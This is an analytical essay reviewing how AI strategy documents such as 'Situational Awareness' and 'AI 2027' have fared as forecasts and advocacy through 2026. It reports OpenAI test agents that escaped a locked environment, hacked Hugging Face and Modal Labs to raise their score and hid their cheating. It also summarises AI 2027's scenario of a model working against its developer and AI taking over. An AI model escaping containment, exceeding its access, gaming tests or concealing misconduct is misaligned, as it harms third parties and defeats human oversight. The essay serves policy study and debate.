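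The public evidence suggests other explanations. Dubach thinks Chinese companies caught up mainly by reading papers and working out how American models were made. Another method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (November 2026) quotes an American official who called distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Guards and isolated computers would stop neither method, because anyone can read a published paper and American companies sell their models' answers to the public. Better security could still protect the labs' unreleased models, but it would not give the United States the long lead that Aschenbrenner expected.

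However, nobody can rule out theft. Successful spying leaves no public trace, so it may be decades before anyone can check the forecast of a leak by mid-2026, as with many claims about Soviet intentions.

The forecast of a government project has until 2028 to come true. In November 2026 Anthropic first sold shares to the public, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which would be surprising if it were about to merge with its rivals under government direction. A frightening accident or attack could still change officials' minds quickly. Aschenbrenner expected such a shock, and compared the likely response to the weeks in March 2020 when the United States suddenly shut down because of Covid-19.

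### What the fund's gains and losses show

The fund, also called Situational Awareness, invested mostly in companies that supply AI's infrastructure. It reported returns of more than 1,000 per cent between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to Lutz (2026) in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30B betting on AI*. It had also borrowed heavily. When AI shares fell in July 2026, the fund lost an estimated $30 billion in a month and had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to the fund Citadel at a 10 per cent discount. Jacobin attributes the fall to the release of a cheap open model by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, the kind of competitor Aschenbrenner had expected to fade. The model beat American ones on some tests.

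On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages. *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reports that his fund lost 65 per cent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September. It must therefore have grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year, so investors' returns depended heavily on when they joined. In the same letter he forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, which is easier to check than the essay's forecast that it would come by the end of the decade.

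Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so a fund makes money when events exceed those expectations. The gains of Aschenbrenner's fund are therefore good evidence that he saw the boom in chips and power before the market did. They are weak evidence about AGI, because a turbine maker earns the same from a data centre whatever the models running there can do.

The crash is equally weak evidence against him, because a fund that invests borrowed money can be forced to sell at a loss even if its long-term view is right. If a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows $200 and buys shares, a 25 per cent fall in those shares costs it $75, three-quarters of its own money, and it may have to sell before prices recover.

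Aschenbrenner had talked of a trade that came closer to testing the larger claim. It was a bet that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise above 10 per cent, as they might if AI made the economy grow extremely fast. Dubach puts the ten-year real rate at 2.0 to 2.4 per cent in May 2026, hardly higher than in mid-2024. Bond investors did not yet expect such growth, though they could be wrong, and Aschenbrenner had described the trade as a long shot.

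His financial interest matters more for judging the essay's advice. Dubach points out that Aschenbrenner's advocacy could raise the value of what he owned, and that the disclosure rules for financial analysts do not apply to essays. The conflict is clearest in the chapter on power, where he recommended natural gas and looser environmental rules for data centres and power lines. Both would help the kinds of companies his fund bought. His financial interest explains his call for a government project less well, because a state takeover might have hurt the private owners of AI labs, and his fund was an early investor in Anthropic. He risked so much money on his forecasts, which suggests that he believed them, but his investments could still have biased him.

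### Does the China argument serve the industry?

Jacobin argues that talk of a new Cold War gives Silicon Valley "crucial insulation from democracy", and calls the essay a foundational text of that view. Its best recent example is Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 described obstacles to building data centres and power supplies as a national security risk. But technology companies objected when the first Trump administration blacklisted Chinese firms, and some chip makers later lobbied against export controls. This suggests that executives stress the Chinese threat when doing so helps them build and play it down when it costs them sales, though it does not show whether the threat is real.

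*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, makes a broader objection based on securitisation theory, which holds that describing something as a security issue helps make it one, and so makes exceptional measures seem justified. On this view, Aschenbrenner's story is dangerous whoever profits from it, because it puts national security first and leads readers to dismiss other responses. The essay argues that he barely considered pausing AI development and was too pessimistic about international cooperation.

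Aschenbrenner's programme would be unwelcome to much of the industry. He wanted strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and an end to chief executives' control over the most powerful systems. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he also defended racing on safety grounds, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous stage to check that it could control its systems, whereas a country two months ahead would lose its lead. He thought a treaty would be unstable because each side would fear that the other was about to break it.

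That argument depends on the United States having a long lead and being willing to use it up. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, the United States has almost no time to spare by Aschenbrenner's standard. A crash programme might shorten its lead further by provoking China into starting one too. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to take notice as American companies built ever larger data centres, but he did not treat this as a reason to hold back.

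Even if the US is in an AI race with China, that need not rule out regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that rules aimed at the long-term dangers of AI would have an effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If so, competition with China, however serious, does not give companies a reason to reject such rules.

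## How has AI 2027 fared as a forecast and as a political document?

In April 2025, ten months after "Situational Awareness", another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes people at every task by the end of 2027. In August 2026, their team estimated that the world was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed depicted. That is a good record for such a specific scenario, but most of the predictions that can be checked so far extended existing trends, and the dates for its explosive AI progress have not yet arrived. "AI 2027" also predicted that China would merge its AI companies' research in mid-2026, which has not happened. JD Vance, the vice president, read the scenario within weeks of publication, though he did not say that it had changed his mind.

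### A forecast with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. In mid-2026 China's leader starts to nationalise the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent, and Chinese spies later steal one of OpenBrain's models. During 2027 OpenBrain's agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. The company then finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against it.

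At this point the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China, and AI systems loyal to Agent-4 eventually take over the world and destroy humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts Agent-4 and builds models it can understand better, and people survive and live in great abundance.

The authors started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

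Aschenbrenner had predicted a government project and recommended it in the same chapter. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to separate prediction from recommendation. They wrote that their scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They added in a footnote that they hoped "what we depict does not come to pass", and they did not endorse many of the actions even in the slowdown ending. But they also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards better futures. A story in which one choice leads to extinction is a warning even without a recommendation, so it is reasonable to judge AI 2027 as advocacy as well as a forecast.

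### Why 2027 was not the authors' median

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors thought AGI would probably arrive by 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that 2027 was their single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

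A forecast's most likely year and its median year differ when it has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent. This forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027, so if it didn't, that would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

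The wording of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* contributed to the confusion. The web version describes AI's progress during 2027 and then says that this "represents roughly our median guess". The authors probably meant how fast AI would improve once it could do most research engineering, because they added that progress might be up to five times slower or faster. But readers could easily take the sentence as a claim about the date.

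### From a podcast to the Senate

The press took up the scenario quickly. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo on his podcast, Interesting Times, as "herald of the apocalypse". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, interviewed Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the scenario was "very, very good" and that much of it would probably come true.

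Douthat then interviewed Vance in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an episode of Interesting Times released on 21 May 2025. The blogger thezvi reproduces the exchange in *AI #117*. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said, meaning Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

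This is better evidence of readership than exists for most advocacy documents, but Vance never said that AI 2027 had persuaded him of anything. Earlier in the interview he had dismissed the idea that AI would cause mass unemployment. Some readers concluded that AI 2027 had failed, because he came away worrying about a race with China. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would consider a pause at all. We would need to know what he thought before he read it to choose between these views.

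There is little sign that the scenario changed the strategic consensus in its first year. In January 2026 *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a survey of what members of Congress had said about AI, found that awareness of AGI was "not widespread" and that both parties were "fixated on China". (Its author warns that such summaries are subjective and noisy.)

A focusing event came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue" AI on 30 September, Chris Painter of METR testified that about 1,200 of the 10,000 agents had joined a shared message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). They had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on the test.

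Kokotajlo was one of five witnesses. In his opening statement, reprinted in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. He asked for much greater transparency, since OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one incident and to spend only six days on its premises. He also asked for a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10 per cent.

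The senators mostly discussed other remedies. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a planned bill by Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, to make AI companies liable for reckless design, and another that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. Most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China.

The senators held a hearing on this subject because of the break-in. Kokotajlo's scenario probably helped get him invited, though he had already been in the news in 2024 as a critic of OpenAI. So far, neither the hearing nor the bills show that *AI 2027* gave Congress a policy, which is unsurprising because it deliberately did not recommend one.

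### How the authors grade themselves

The authors express their results as a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed AI 2027 depicted. Dividing the depicted waiting time by the multiplier gives the adjusted waiting time. At a multiplier of 0.75, an event depicted in December 2026, 20 months after publication, should arrive after 20/0.75, or about 27 months, in July 2027.

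In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

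The table includes results from both the February grading and a second one in August.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
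| Leading American company's lead over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Begins in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Public attention to AI, by a survey measure | Rising | No progress |

The SWE-bench forecast shows why the authors grade the pace of progress as well as the scores. The best models already scored 72 per cent when AI 2027 was written. It forecast a rise of 13 points, to 85 per cent, but the actual rise was 2.5 points, to 74.5 per cent. The actual score was therefore 88 per cent of the predicted one, though progress was only about a fifth as fast as forecast.

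In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also changed what they counted, and it is unclear whether this raised or lowered the estimate. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, but also dropped the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. Revenue had certainly grown faster since February, and was further ahead of the scenario than before.

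Kokotajlo and colleagues called their forecast of public attention their biggest error, but wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but people who work on AI mostly talk to others who care about it, so the survey is safer to rely on than their impression. They have a better case for leaving public attention out of the pace multiplier, because it does not affect how fast AI improves.

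### How the choice of average changes the result

The February figure of 65 per cent is an average across categories such as computing power, revenue and test scores. Depending on the method, it could be from 58 to 66 per cent. For the individual predictions, the authors found a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Suppose all seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, spread over four categories, ran at half the forecast speed. The average prediction would have a multiplier of 11/15, or 0.73, but the average category would have a multiplier of 3/5, or 0.6. The authors prefer to average the categories because they are mainly uncertain about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power, not about how much companies will buy. This choice is sensible, and it gave them a worse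 grade than averaging the predictions would have.

The choice of multiplier greatly affects the dates. An event that AI 2027 placed 20 months after publication would arrive in about April 2027 at a multiplier of 0.84, but in about February 2028 at 0.58.

One category, the growth of AI models' time horizons, is especially hard to grade because the authors' published graph of expected growth contained an error. METR measures time horizons, which are the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, judged by how long they take a skilled person. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons have grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve, which shows what the authors' forecasting model actually implied. The corrected curve is the fairer test of that model, but readers saw the published one, so it is fairer to judge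 the document by that.

More fundamentally, all these grades mainly test the more predictable part of the forecast. AI 2027 based its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 its story depends on AI accelerating AI research, which the authors called "inherently much less predictable". If the trends continue at three-quarters of the expected speed, that is good evidence about the trends, but much weaker evidence about whether research will then speed up many times over, which is the claim sceptics dispute.

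The best early test of that claim is "uplift", or how much AI speeds up research. AI 2027 predicted that AI would make software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February its authors rated uplift well behind that pace. In November METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that uplift may have caught up since, although METR was measuring how fast the models were improving overall.

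### Median dates that moved both ways

AI 2027's authors moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The milestone in the table is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Somewhat later than 2027 | 2030, for a slightly stronger milestone |
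| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long a time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. This second change rests on his judgement rather than a measurement, and at a steady four months per doubling it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

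Moving in both directions is what one would expect of forecasters who respond to evidence. The remaining disagreement says more about how uncertain the dates are. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and see the same data, but in August their medians were more than two years apart. Lifland's range was enormous. He put a 10 per cent chance on an automated coder by June 2027, and still allowed a 10 per cent chance that it would not exist by October 2070. (The authors revised their dates again in November.)

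Since August, the forecasts have also come with a condition: they apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If a government slows development and AI advances later than predicted, that will not make the forecasts wrong. The authors think this condition makes the forecasts more informative, but it also makes them harder to check.

### What was wrong with the original timelines model?

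Readers found technical problems in *AI 2027* almost immediately. The commenter Peter Johnson reported under its launch post on the forum LessWrong that the model behind the dates was "almost entirely non-sensitive" to how long a task AI could currently do. This was a serious charge because the model was supposed to use that figure to estimate how long AI would take to reach the level of an expert programmer.

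The trouble came from an assumption that progress would accelerate. In many of the model's simulations, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If each takes 10 per cent less and the first takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total time for *n* doublings never exceeds 10*T*, where *T* is the length of the first. If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, whatever its starting value.

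If AI needs 10 more doublings to reach the target, it will take 50 months at a steady five months per doubling, or about 33 under the accelerating assumption. If today's AI were a million times worse, it would need 30 doublings. That would take 150 months at the steady pace, a delay of 100 months, but only 48 under the accelerating assumption, a delay of 15. The model then shortened the forecast time further by assuming that AI would speed up research.

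Johnson estimated that 40 to 45 per cent of the simulations worked this way, which was enough to fix the median within a few years almost regardless of the starting point. He thought the authors should have stated this assumption prominently, not just in a table. He also objected that they had chosen their parameters by intuition, so nobody could reproduce them.

One of the authors replied that the medians in Johnson's own graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, which were "very different results". He argued that the most likely year stayed near 2027 or 2028, partly because the growth of investment and research staff would probably slow around 2029. After talking to Johnson, he accepted that the model gave unreasonable results when the starting time horizon was very short, and agreed to make some changes. The concession was limited, since nobody thought AI's time horizon had really started a million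 times shorter. But it confirmed that the dates depended heavily on an assumption about future acceleration, and much less on measured ability than readers would have supposed.

The team built a new model at the end of 2025, but by August 2026 the team was listing "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo assumes that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder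 would arrive in May 2028.

The date this version forecasts does depend on the speed-up it assumes at the start. METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which it thought was an underestimate. If the true figure today is 1.2, the date moves to about May 2029. The authors were encouraged that extrapolating time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue gave similar dates. But the same three people chose the parameters for all these methods, and admitted they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

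### Do outside graders agree?

An independent volunteer in Hamburg tracks 53 of AI 2027's predictions. After about a year, 14 were confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. So 27 of the 53, or 51 per cent, were on schedule or better. Excluding the 22 that were emerging or not yet testable, the share is 27 of 31, or 87 per cent. Neither figure can be converted into a pace multiplier, because a prediction counts as "behind" whether it comes true a month late or a year late.

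The tracker's results broadly match the authors' own, but they are not fully independent because the tracker uses the authors' grading as one of its reference points. AI agents gather the evidence and propose each change for the volunteer to approve. The volunteer argues that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before the scenario's agents become that good at hacking. But finding flaws is itself a capability, so this looks more like uneven progress than risks arriving before capabilities.

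Another outside reviewer was harsher, noting that uplift had moved at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace in the February grading. The reviewer considered the 65 per cent average misleading because the whole forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development. The authors replied that the low figure came mostly from lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in April 2025. Uplift had therefore only just reached their original starting point by the end of the year, but they said it had increased at a rate similar to their forecast.

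This is a fair answer about the rate, but the reviewer was right about the schedule. If AI started behind the forecast and improves at the predicted rate, it will reach each level late. Commenters on the launch post had also warned that AI 2027 overrated the coding agents of April 2025, and one of its authors said at the time that he was inclined to agree.

### Right about pace, misleading about politics?

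The pace multiplier corrects only errors of timing. If revenue or test scores grow more slowly than forecast, one can move the dates back and keep the rest of the story. Political decisions can't be adjusted this way, because governments may never take them. Progress towards China nationalising its AI companies, for example, can't be meaningfully expressed as 75 per cent of the forecast pace. In August the authors wrote that they would probably have heard by then if China had merged its projects and prioritised acquiring computing power.

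Such errors matter because AI 2027 is built around a race between OpenBrain and DeepCent. A reader could easily conclude that the main question is which country wins, though the authors were at least as worried that nobody would be able to control the resulting AI. One commenter on the launch post reasoned that if Chinese leaders believed the scenario, they should probably blockade Taiwan "tomorrow" to equalise access to chips. The authors said in a footnote that they were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they could not control how governments would use the story.

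American officials worried about how China would respond to the AI 2027 scenario, but many people in China read accounts that left out China's role in it. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study of articles and posts from the first few days, found that many omitted the race with the United States and DeepCent, the scenario's fictional Chinese AI company, and concentrated on the technical forecast.

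Vance and most of the senators would have worried about China without *AI 2027*, since American officials had for years treated new technology as a contest with China. The scenario probably reinforced that view more than it created it. At the September hearing, Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned the assumption behind that view by asking why the Chinese government, which had severely restricted the internet and social media, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy.

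American politics has also changed in ways that AI 2027 did not depict for 2026. Its late-2026 chapter includes a 10,000-person protest in Washington and a quiet increase in Pentagon contracts. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told senators that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who head Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", though he said they had not yet done so in any meaningful way. The attack on Hugging Face is the more obvious cause of this change, but AI 2027 may have contributed, in which case part of its political forecast failed because people took its warning seriously.

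AI 2027's most important political error may be the lead it gives OpenBrain. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, so one company's managers can decide whether to slow down. But at the end of 2025, the leading companies were at most two months apart. A company that stopped for three months to check its models could fall behind a competitor in the same city, whatever China did. Kokotajlo's proposal to the Senate fits this situation better than the slowdown ending, because a limit on every company's research does not require any of them to have a lead. The same is true of the international slowdown in the team's later plan, AI 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

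## What became of other AI strategy documents?

"Situational Awareness" and AI 2027 are unusually famous, so they are a poor guide to what AI strategy documents usually achieve. In 2021 several of a congressional commission's proposals became law or policy, but most of those already had strong support. There is little sign that any government acted on "Superintelligence Strategy" or "AI as Normal Technology", both published in 2025. In 2026 AI company employees, the AI 2027 team and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all called for ways to slow AI down. They had more success with the heads of other AI companies than with the White House, and an attack by OpenAI's agents that July probably did more than any text to change the companies' positions.

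### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners told the president and Congress that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They thought China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years if nothing changed. They also supplied draft legislation, which is an advantage in Kingdon's model.

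| What the commission proposed | What followed |
|---|---|
| Grants and tax credits for American chip factories | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion and a 25 per cent tax credit |
| Joint controls with the Netherlands and Japan on selling chip-making machines to China | The United States acted in October 2022, and the other two in 2023 |
| A national pool of computing power for AI researchers | A pilot opened in January 2024 |
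| A technology council led by the vice president | The Biden administration did not create one |
| A university to train digital experts for the government | Congress did not found one |
| $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026 | Federal spending stayed far below this |

The commission's recommendations were adopted mainly where others wanted the same thing. Senators introduced a chip subsidy bill in June 2020, and Congress authorised the subsidies in January 2021, two months before the final report. A chip shortage that stopped car factories then kept up the pressure to fund them. Well before 2021, American officials had also pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The proposed council and university were more distinctive ideas and would have been better evidence of the commission's influence, but neither was created.

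This may understate the influence of the commission, which had been publishing interim recommendations since 2019. Congress adopted some of them in the same January 2021 law, so the commission may have helped start the movement that its final report joined. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, took a job in the White House in 2021 and could argue for the commission's ideas in person, so it is hard to tell what the report itself added.

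The warning about China covers the period to 2031. It looks more plausible now that Chinese open models have nearly caught up with the best public American ones. But the commissioners said what would happen if the United States did not change course, and it later did so on chips, so the warning will be hard to judge even in 2031.

### "Superintelligence Strategy" and deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Schmidt published another strategy paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Four months earlier, another congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* advised national security officials against such a programme, arguing that China would notice it and try to stop the United States from building a decisive weapon.

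*Superintelligence Strategy* argued that states would deter one another through what it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals could first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its power supply or computers with malware, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. If every country expected this, none would have much to gain from a dash for superintelligence. To make the arrangement more stable, the paper recommended that governments agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection. It also recommended tighter control of AI chips and more chip production at home.

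Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals might not see the danger in time. Satellites can photograph data centres but can't detect improvements in algorithms. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and everyone can tell whether an attack has happened. Under the sabotage doctrine, a country would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against an opponent that may have nuclear weapons. The damage might also be temporary, because companies can keep copies of their models in several places.

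Hendrycks has replied that deterrence is still better than the alternatives. That may be true, but he and his co-authors also claimed that mutual sabotage already described the position of the leading AI powers, and events in 2026 count against this. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was writing that AI's ability to build its own successors had made progress "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. If any development should have provoked sabotage, it was this one, yet there is no public case of a state sabotaging a rival's training run. (A successful covert attack might look like an ordinary technical failure, so the evidence is not conclusive.)

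No government is known to have adopted the doctrine. In July 2025, the Trump administration said it would explore ways to verify where advanced chips are, which resembles the chip controls that Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed. But in January 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security had already proposed building controls into chips, so the idea did not depend on their paper. So far, the paper has mainly contributed a name for the doctrine and a set of arguments for analysts to dispute.

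### Was "AI as Normal Technology" right about slow diffusion?

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was published in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027, and argued nearly the opposite. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argued that AI methods can improve quickly, but that building useful products and reorganising work around them is slow. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals and banks also have good reasons, and often legal duties, to test a new system before relying on it.

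Because Narayanan and Kapoor expected governments to have decades to adapt, they advised making society more resilient, for example by improving defences against hackers. They advised against drastic steps such as restricting who may build powerful AI, which they thought would create a danger of its own by concentrating the technology in a few companies.

Their central forecast cannot be proven wrong soon, because they spoke of decades and did not say how low AI adoption should still be in 2026 or 2030. A defender can always say that the change is still under way. They deserve the same criticism for this as the Rumsfeld Commission.

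The software industry, though, has already adopted AI much faster than the essay led readers to expect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models now produced most of the code at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write a sensible line. Software firms are a favourable case, because their staff understand the tools and few regulations slow them down. But much other office work also has no factories to rebuild before it can adopt AI. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI agents have also become much better at freelance projects. The index measures ability, not use, so it does not refute the essay, but it removes one reason to expect use to grow slowly.

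The July attack is more damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safety. They argued that organisations would not trust AI with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. But the OpenAI agents that attacked other companies were taking a test, and nobody had yet decided to trust them with anything, so caution by customers offered no protection against an accident in the developer's own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the attack supports their call for stronger defences, since the agents got in through weaknesses at the companies they attacked.

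Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", have narrowed their disagreement with the AI 2027 team. In an article written with members of that team in late 2025, they agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if strong AGI arrived and spread within a decade. The remaining dispute is largely about whether and when that will happen. Evidence about automated AI research will do more to settle it than adoption figures for today's products.

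The essay's influence on American policy is doubtful, even though the government did avoid emergency measures. President Trump gave a different reason for avoiding them, telling reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He was describing AI as decisive, which contradicts the essay's view that it is a normal technology.

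### AI 2040 and the employees' letter

In July 2026 the AI 2027 team turned from prediction to open advocacy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to act and delay it until 2040. The team hoped to show policymakers step by step how such a delay could work. One reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that it would persuade politicians, who "don't know or care about what an acausal trade is". (An acausal trade is a kind of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate.)

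The team behind Plan A was very lucky with its timing. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) covered the scenario on 9 July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and the cloud provider Modal Labs, to get a better score. The team had not planned this timing, and Scott Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the release had first slipped and then moved forward. Still, the team had a complete proposal ready twelve days before an event that made people want one, as Kingdon thought policy entrepreneurs should.

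So far it has not been enough. According to Amodei, the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but almost any proposal for cooperation would have included something like it. A ten-year delay agreed between rivals is much more to ask, and after five months it is too early to judge whether governments will agree to it.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It mainly asked the United States to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). By early August Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company.

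Employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter asking for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, but they did not say it was necessary yet. This made the letter easy to endorse. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, a position a company could take without changing anything it was doing.

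### Amodei's essays and the charge of "regulatory capture"

Amodei asked for a slowdown at once, writing on 12 September that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. One reason was that AI was speeding up AI research. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which he thought the agents had behaved like a fanatical group, sacrificing themselves for its success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

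He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whether or not other companies did.

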